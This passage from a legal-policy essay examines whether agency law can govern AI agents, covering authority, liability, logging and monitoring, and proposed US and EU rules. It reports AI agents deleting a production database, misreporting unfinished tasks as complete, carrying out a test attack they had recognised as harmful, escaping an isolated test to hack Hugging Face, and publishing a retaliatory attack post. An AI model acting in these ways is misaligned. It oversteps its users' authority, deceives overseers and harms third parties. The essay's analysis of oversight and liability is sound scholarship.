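These proposals have a clear advantage over penalties because they work on software that penalties can't deter. But technical limits can differ from the limits of an agent's authority. The card company stopped the $24 million purchase because Marla couldn't pay, and would have approved a $4,000 book that she didn't want either. At PocketOS, the hosting company's API accepted a valid token and deleted the database. An API can enforce only the limits that somebody has set, and principals cannot foresee everything, which is why agency law needs a doctrine of implied authority.

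Some agents can also avoid specialised APIs. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, can execute any command the user could type into the terminal. But they argue that it would still face logins and other checks by the services it tried to use.

A website's legal power to exclude agents is less certain than it was when Desai and Riedl wrote. They cite a March 2026 injunction that stopped the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon's site. JOLT Digest, from Harvard's law and technology journal, reports that a federal appeals court vacated the injunction in August. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers, because the agent operated through the browser on the user's machine. On that view, the user was accessing Amazon with the agent's help. Desai and Riedl said their point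 did not depend on the outcome, and sites can still use technical barriers. But the ruling makes it harder to rely on the courts when those barriers fail.

Another weakness of training and explanations is that a model's words may not match its conduct. The model in the UK test could identify an attack as harmful and still carry it out. Desai and Riedl themselves warn that an explanation may not reflect how a system reached its decision and can give users false comfort. They also suggest that developers can require software to report information and leave it "little room to disobey". This is plausible for an automatic log of purchases, but not for an agent's own account of its work, since agents have reported unfinished tasks as complete.

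### DeMott's case against legal agency

When safeguards fail and someone suffers a loss, the AI agent's legal status matters. DeMott, who drafted the Restatement, addresses it in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), which Mik reviews in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026). According to Mik, DeMott regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and as the legal agent of neither, even if it can work independently.

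Under the Restatement, only persons can be legal agents. Agency requires consent, and Mik adds that a legal agent needs assets because it may be liable for losses. Software has no legal capacity to consent or own anything. The Australian scholar Adrian McCullagh reaches the same conclusion from British, Australian and American law, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026).

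DeMott also warns that borrowing selectively from agency law risks "unmooring legal terminology from the doctrinal specifics" that give it meaning. Desai and Riedl describe a rule that illustrates this risk. If a legal agent makes a contract without revealing that there is a principal, the third party can hold the agent personally to the deal, which gives the agent a reason to disclose the principal. If an AI agent orders 5,000 phone chargers without mentioning its user, the manufacturer can't hold the AI agent to the deal, because software can't be a party to a contract. Kolt avoids much of this criticism by using agency law only as a lens, but his references to duties owed by AI agents could still encourage the confusion DeMott warns about.

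Treating software as a legal agent could also have results its users would dislike, because the law generally treats a principal as knowing what their agent knows about the work. Suppose an AI agent processes 40,000 product reviews while choosing chargers, and one review describes a fire. The user might be treated as knowing about the danger, even though no human had read the review. Mik suggests that this knowledge could even include facts the software might reasonably have inferred.

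DeMott thinks imputing this knowledge could simplify litigation and reduce the problems caused by opaque software. Mik is more cautious, because the rule developed for knowledge in human brains and it is difficult to extract what a neural network has stored in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *The Phantom Agent* partly answers this concern by arguing that the law has never treated intent as simply a fact about someone's inner state, and that courts routinely infer or impute it. A similar approach to knowledge would let a court avoid asking what software "really" knows, but the court would still have to decide how much to impute. Imputing only the records an agent handled during the task would be more workable than imputing everything in its training, though even those records could be far more than a human manager would read.

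### Does the customer see one party or two?

DeMott would still consider borrowing the doctrine of apparent authority. A legal agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for the principal. If Sam had told Bob that Alberta could sign the contract of sale, Bob could have held Sam to her signature, even if Sam had privately told her only to find a buyer. Similarly, a company that told customers its chatbot could approve refunds might have to honour the refunds it approved, whatever instructions the company had given it.

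Mik doubts that apparent authority fits many dealings with AI agents. The doctrine requires the customer to perceive an agent and a principal, but someone using a shopping bot on Amazon may think they are dealing directly with Amazon. Mik also suggests that the doctrine may be redundant, because if the bot is a tool, the company using it can be liable without reference to the bot's authority.

The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) supports that objection. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline refused to give it. Desai and Riedl report that Air Canada denied liability for information provided by its "agents, servants, or representatives". British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. Mik explains that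 the tribunal regarded the chatbot as part of the website.

But that chatbot was giving information on the airline's own site. A manufacturer that receives an order from a shop owner's AI agent, by contrast, can see that the agent and the owner are distinct. It may reasonably want to know whether the agent can commit the owner to a five-year contract, and the owner's words and conduct are sensible evidence of that.

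Apparent authority could also protect the owner. If everything a tool did were binding on its user, a customer who talked a vending agent into giving away a games console might be entitled to keep it. Apparent authority would make that claim harder, because the customer would need to have reasonably believed that the agent was authorized to give the console away. Contract law's rules on mistake might have the same effect, though. The doctrine is least helpful when two AI agents deal with each other, as Mik notes, because there may be no human on either side with a belief about anyone's authority.

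### Does greater autonomy strengthen the case for agency law?

Chopra and White, quoted by Desai and Riedl, argue that once artificial agents "wield significant amounts of executive power", nothing would be gained by denying them legal personality. A program that negotiates and chooses suppliers resembles an employee more than a tool, and the law already has rules about what employees may do.

Greater autonomy makes only part of agency law a better fit for AI agents. As an AI agent gains discretion, rules for interpreting its instructions become more useful. But agency also requires the principal to have control and the legal agent to be answerable for its conduct, and more autonomy can weaken that control without making the software answerable. A principal can safely give a human agent wide discretion partly because the law can hold that person responsible for abusing it.

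Legal personality could fill this gap in theory, but Desai and Riedl fear that companies would use it to shift blame onto their software, much as Air Canada appeared to do. A legislature could require each AI agent to hold money for compensation. The money would help victims even if the agent did not care about losing it, so the requirement need not create Oliver's conflict of interest. But requiring companies to carry insurance could also compensate victims, without making the software a legal person.

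In an article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. The law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. They have acted through human officeholders who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents reverse this arrangement because they can act without legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable responsible human.

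DeMott's description of AI agents as instruments avoids these difficulties but does not settle every case. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that ordinary rules on defective products and warnings can govern pure tool use. It treats separately cases where a person and an AI system plan together, or where the system drifts into harmful conduct on its own. In those cases, the user may not have fully chosen the outcome, and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. The PocketOS deletion seems to be such a case. Calling the agent a tool rules out holding the software itself liable, but leaves open how to divide the loss among PocketOS, its data host and the companies that supplied the agent.

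## What rules and safeguards do Kolt and others propose?

Kolt organises his proposals around three principles. Inclusivity concerns whose interests an AI agent serves, visibility concerns what people can find out about it, and liability concerns who pays when it causes harm. He offers them as groundwork for new rules and technical systems, so other scholars and legislators have to supply much of the detail.

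### Beyond loyalty to one user

Kolt thinks the traditional aim of alignment research, getting one AI agent to pursue one person's goals, is too narrow. An agent that served only its user would help a fraudster as readily as anyone else. Even an honest user's agent, if it ran an online shop, might charge some customers unfair prices or buy stock whose production severely damages the environment.

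Agency law has a model for serving several people at once. Section 3.16 of the Restatement covers "coprincipals", who share a legal agent. Kolt also points to trust law, which can require a trustee to treat several beneficiaries impartially. Getting every principal's consent is another way to handle a conflict, but it is hardly practical for an AI agent with millions of users.

The model fits less well than Kolt suggests. Section 3.16 could help with an AI agent that manages a couple's household budget, because both of them have chosen to use it. People who live downstream of a polluting factory have not appointed anyone, so agency law treats them as third parties. Kolt also cites a passage from Dalley that gives a better reason to protect outsiders, which is that delegation lets a principal do more business and so exposes the public to more risk. Protecting outsiders for this reason does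 not require making them principals.

Kolt leaves the hardest questions open. A user may want inconsistent things, and two users may want opposite things, as when one company's AI agents represent both the buyer and the seller of a product. The company may also expect its agents to serve its own commercial interests to some degree, because it spent money on them. An agent might also serve an abstract purpose rather than a particular person, as some human fiduciaries do.

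Until someone answers these questions, inclusivity could weaken the duty of loyalty. A developer whose shopping agent favours advertisers could say it was balancing several legitimate interests. Kolt quotes Lina Khan and David Pozen's warning that a fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction".

### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues, who coined the term "AI henchman", would instead use law to limit an agent's loyalty. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they want developers to design agents used in high-stakes settings to refuse illegal actions, even when these would advance the principal's goals. They would impose legal duties directly on such agents without necessarily making them legal persons. Developers would not have to translate every statute into code, because AI systems can already reason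 about laws written in ordinary language. A future agent might identify the law that applies, keep up with changes to it and seek help in difficult cases.

Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to put a forged safety mark on untested phone chargers because marked ones sell for $5 more. A law-following agent would refuse because the forgery is illegal, regardless of the profit. An agent built on Kolt's principle would have to weigh the owner's profit against the buyers' safety. It should also refuse, but Kolt does not say how much weight each interest gets, so the owner could dispute the refusal.

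The two proposals differ when harmful conduct is legal. If the polluting factory complies with local law, a law-following agent may buy from it, but an inclusive agent would have a reason to look for another supplier.

Law is the better minimum because legislatures and courts have already made many of the trade-offs, and an outsider can check whether an agent complied. Human legal agents work under a similar limit, since their duty to follow instructions covers only lawful ones. But an AI agent that can reason about the law may still disobey it, as the UK government's test of Claude Mythos 5 showed.

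### Making agents visible

In some ways AI agents are easier to inspect than people. Kolt notes that they can record their own activities automatically, and that developers know how they built an agent and what data they trained it on. Developers can also read an agent's intermediate reasoning, although it may not reflect how the agent actually reached a decision. Researchers can run experiments that would be impossible with employees. In one, they trained models to deceive in order to find out whether safety measures would work.

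People outside the leading companies can see much less. Kolt discusses one proposal for identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring, and another for giving auditors more access to the underlying models. Each would reveal something different:

| Measure | What it would reveal | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | That a supplier is dealing with an AI agent, and perhaps whose it is | What the user authorized the agent to do |
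| Activity log | Which orders, messages and deletions the agent made, and when | Why it made them |
| Real-time monitoring | Unusual activity while someone may still be able to stop it | Harm that looks like normal business |
| Auditor access | Weaknesses in a model's code, training data or safety tests | What an agent does later with a customer's tools and passwords |

An attack in July 2026 shows how far such measures might help. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July that a swarm of AI agents had hacked part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about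 700 of them had carried out the attack.

Investigators evidently had enough records to reconstruct what happened, but the records did not prevent it. Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agents they were if the agents had carried identifiers and kept them after escaping from a test.

Logs are also only useful if someone examines them. At a Senate hearing in September, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended preserving agents' written reasoning, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Agents can produce thousands of words of reasoning for a single action, so other AI systems would probably do much of the reading.

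Part of Kolt's account of opaque models is now out of date. He writes that attempts to reverse-engineer language models focus mainly on "toy models" much smaller than commercial ones. Researchers have also applied such methods to full-size commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

It is still difficult, however, to explain fully how a large model works internally. A company could reasonably investigate an agent on the basis of partial findings, but a court should be wary of treating them as proof of why the agent acted.

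### The US AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would write some of these ideas into law for agents that consumers use online. It would let people appoint an AI agent to shop, post content or manage accounts for them on large platforms, and the platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair terms. In return, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains, the agents and in effect their providers would have to:

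- follow the user's instructions and expectations, and avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm;
- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person;
- protect the user's data and not use it for advertising or profiling;
- keep auditable records in real time.

Users could not waive these duties, so providers could not remove them through terms of service. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would register providers and could remove those that broke the rules from the register. The government's standards institute, NIST, would identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity and the scope of the user's consent. A shop could then check what an agent had permission to do before accepting its order, which could help with a problem agency law leaves unsolved.

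The bill does not specify when an AI agent can bind its user to a contract, or who bears the loss when the agent exceeds its authority. *Acting with AI* gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He told the organisers he couldn't pay, and they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

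The bill also does not cover an agent that controls the user's own browser, which is how Perplexity's shopping agent operated on Amazon.

The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* lists Warner as the only sponsor. He introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. No news of further progress had appeared by early December.

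### The EU AI Act

The European Union already has a general law on AI, which came into force in August 2024. Gardhouse and colleagues find that it applies to most AI agents in principle but fits them poorly. The law's most demanding rules for AI systems cover only those it classes as "high-risk", largely because of their intended use, but an agent's risks also depend on the tools and permissions that customers give it. In a study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

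Those rules will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them. But deployers, who are closest to what an agent does, have no clear duty to carry out the providers' oversight measures. A voluntary code for general-purpose models lists identification methods and incident monitoring as possible safeguards, but lets companies decide whether they need them.

Monitoring is weakest after release. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that regulators get most of their information before a product reaches the market, and later updates can be periodic reports. Companies must report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to their system. That link is hard to establish when the harm results from a combination of a model, an outside tool and a customer's settings. The companies that supply such tools often fall outside the Act's main categories.

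National authorities enforce the rules for high-risk systems, while the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office also takes over when the same company built both the model and the system. It reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, in six units, some of which do not work on enforcement. Its senior technical staff earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute.

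These shortages matter more because individuals cannot sue under the Act, although other EU laws may allow them to. Gardhouse and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and pooling information in a central body such as the AI Office. But the office might struggle to use the extra information without more technical staff.

### Who should pay?

In a hypothetical case, Ana gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million selling phone chargers online. The agent appoints a marketing subagent, which another company built and runs. The subagent posts on review sites that a rival's charger has set fire to four homes. There were no fires, but the rival loses $80,000 in sales. Neither Ana nor anyone at the two companies read the posts before they appeared.

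Something similar may already have happened. According to *Acting with AI*, a software maintainer reported in February 2026 that a coding agent had published a personal attack after its code was rejected. The agent's operator had let it blog freely and reportedly did not review the post.

Under agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has over the agent. Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, warns that applying this rule to AI agents would reward people for failing to control them. Ana could say she left everything to the software, and the companies could say it acted on its own.

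Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. If Ana would have had to supervise a human marketer, she would have to take comparable care with software. California's law AB 316 adopts part of this idea by preventing anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence. But ruling out that defence does not determine how to share the $80,000.

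Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Relevant factors include access to safety test results and the ability to change an agent's design. The marketing company could have tested its subagent and blocked unsupported safety claims. The main agent's developer could have restricted what its agent asks subagents to do. Ana could have insisted on approving public statements, but she could not inspect either system, and much of her money is tied up in stock. The marketing company should therefore bear most of the loss, and the developer should share it if its agent set no limits on the subagent.

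The two parts of Kolt's test can conflict. If the marketing company were a start-up with no assets, it would still have been best placed to prevent the harm, but it could not pay. Compulsory insurance would be better than holding another company liable just because it can pay.

### When does liability arise?

Under section 7.04 of the Restatement, a principal is liable for an agent's wrongful act if the act was within the agent's actual authority or the principal ratified it (approved it afterwards). Ana asked for sales, and a reasonable agent would not take that as permission to invent fires. But if she read the posts, saw her orders rise and decided to leave the posts up, a court applying a similar rule could find that she had ratified them.

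Section 7.05 adds liability for carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The marketing company would be liable if it had carelessly released its subagent without checking whether it lied about competitors. Ana would be liable if she had ignored a warning that it published without review.

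*Acting with AI* proposes that courts use activity logs to find where an agent departed from the work its user had authorized. If the logs show that the main agent told the subagent only to promote Ana's chargers, the fault probably lies with the marketing company's system. If they show that it told the subagent to frighten the rival's customers, the main agent's developer bears more of the responsibility.

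Section 7.05 limits liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits software that behaves so unpredictably. *Acting with AI* reports an argument that courts could ask whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. Nobody could have predicted a story about four burning homes, but false advertising would meet that test, since an agent that Bottleneck Labs told to grow a business had already lied and sent spam. The paper accepts that this argument may establish a duty of care, but notes that it does not show how to divide fault among several parties.

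US legislators are debating where to set the threshold for liability. Roll Call reported that in September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness generally means ignoring a serious risk, so Ana's rival might recover nothing from a company that simply forgot to run a test.

At the Senate hearing, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for harm without proof of fault. People harmed by an AI would not have to show what anyone had foreseen, but developers would also pay for some accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented.

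### How careful must an agent be?

Where liability depends on fault, a court also needs a standard of care. Section 8.08 requires a legal agent to act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances, and it takes account of any special skills the agent has. Kolt infers that an AI agent built for a particular field should meet a higher standard than a general-purpose one working in that field. Under this approach, the marketing subagent should check a claim about fires before publishing it, but a court might expect less of a general assistant that wrote the same post.

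Kolt sees a perverse incentive in this rule. Large developers such as OpenAI and Google might avoid making specialised agents to escape the higher standard. Smaller companies with fewer resources would then build them, and might make them less safe.

One solution is to base the standard on the task, not on how the developer describes the product. Any agent that publishes safety claims would have to check them, whether its developer sold it as a marketing specialist or a general assistant. This fits Ayres and Balkin's principle, because Ana would expect the same care from any person she paid for that work.

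*Acting with AI* offers a starting point for such a standard. Its "Reasonable Agent" would check the limits on its task, be open about what it does and does not know, confirm important steps with the user, and keep records that investigators can use. The subagent failed at least the second requirement when it presented something it had made up as fact.

### Finding someone to hold responsible

All of these rules assume that the rival can find somebody to sue. Shruti Rajagopalan's article, which Marginal Revolution excerpts, considers what happens when that is not possible. She distinguishes agents that one company builds and deploys, agents with a separate but known developer and deployer, and agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. She tests agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability on them, and all five fail for the third type.

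Making the agent a legal person would not help the rival, because the agent would still have no assets and no human representative, and no one could make it stop. Rajagopalan therefore puts enforcement against identifiable people first. She borrows six requirements from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's lifetime, and a power to suspend it. If these had applied to the marketing subagent, the rival could have traced it to a company with money to pay, and a regulator could have stopped the posts.

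Someone who wants to avoid liability might not register, so platforms would have to turn unregistered agents away. They could do this under the AI AGENT Act, which requires providers to register before their agents can use the access it guarantees. In Ana's case, the review sites would have had to check the subagent's registration before letting it post.
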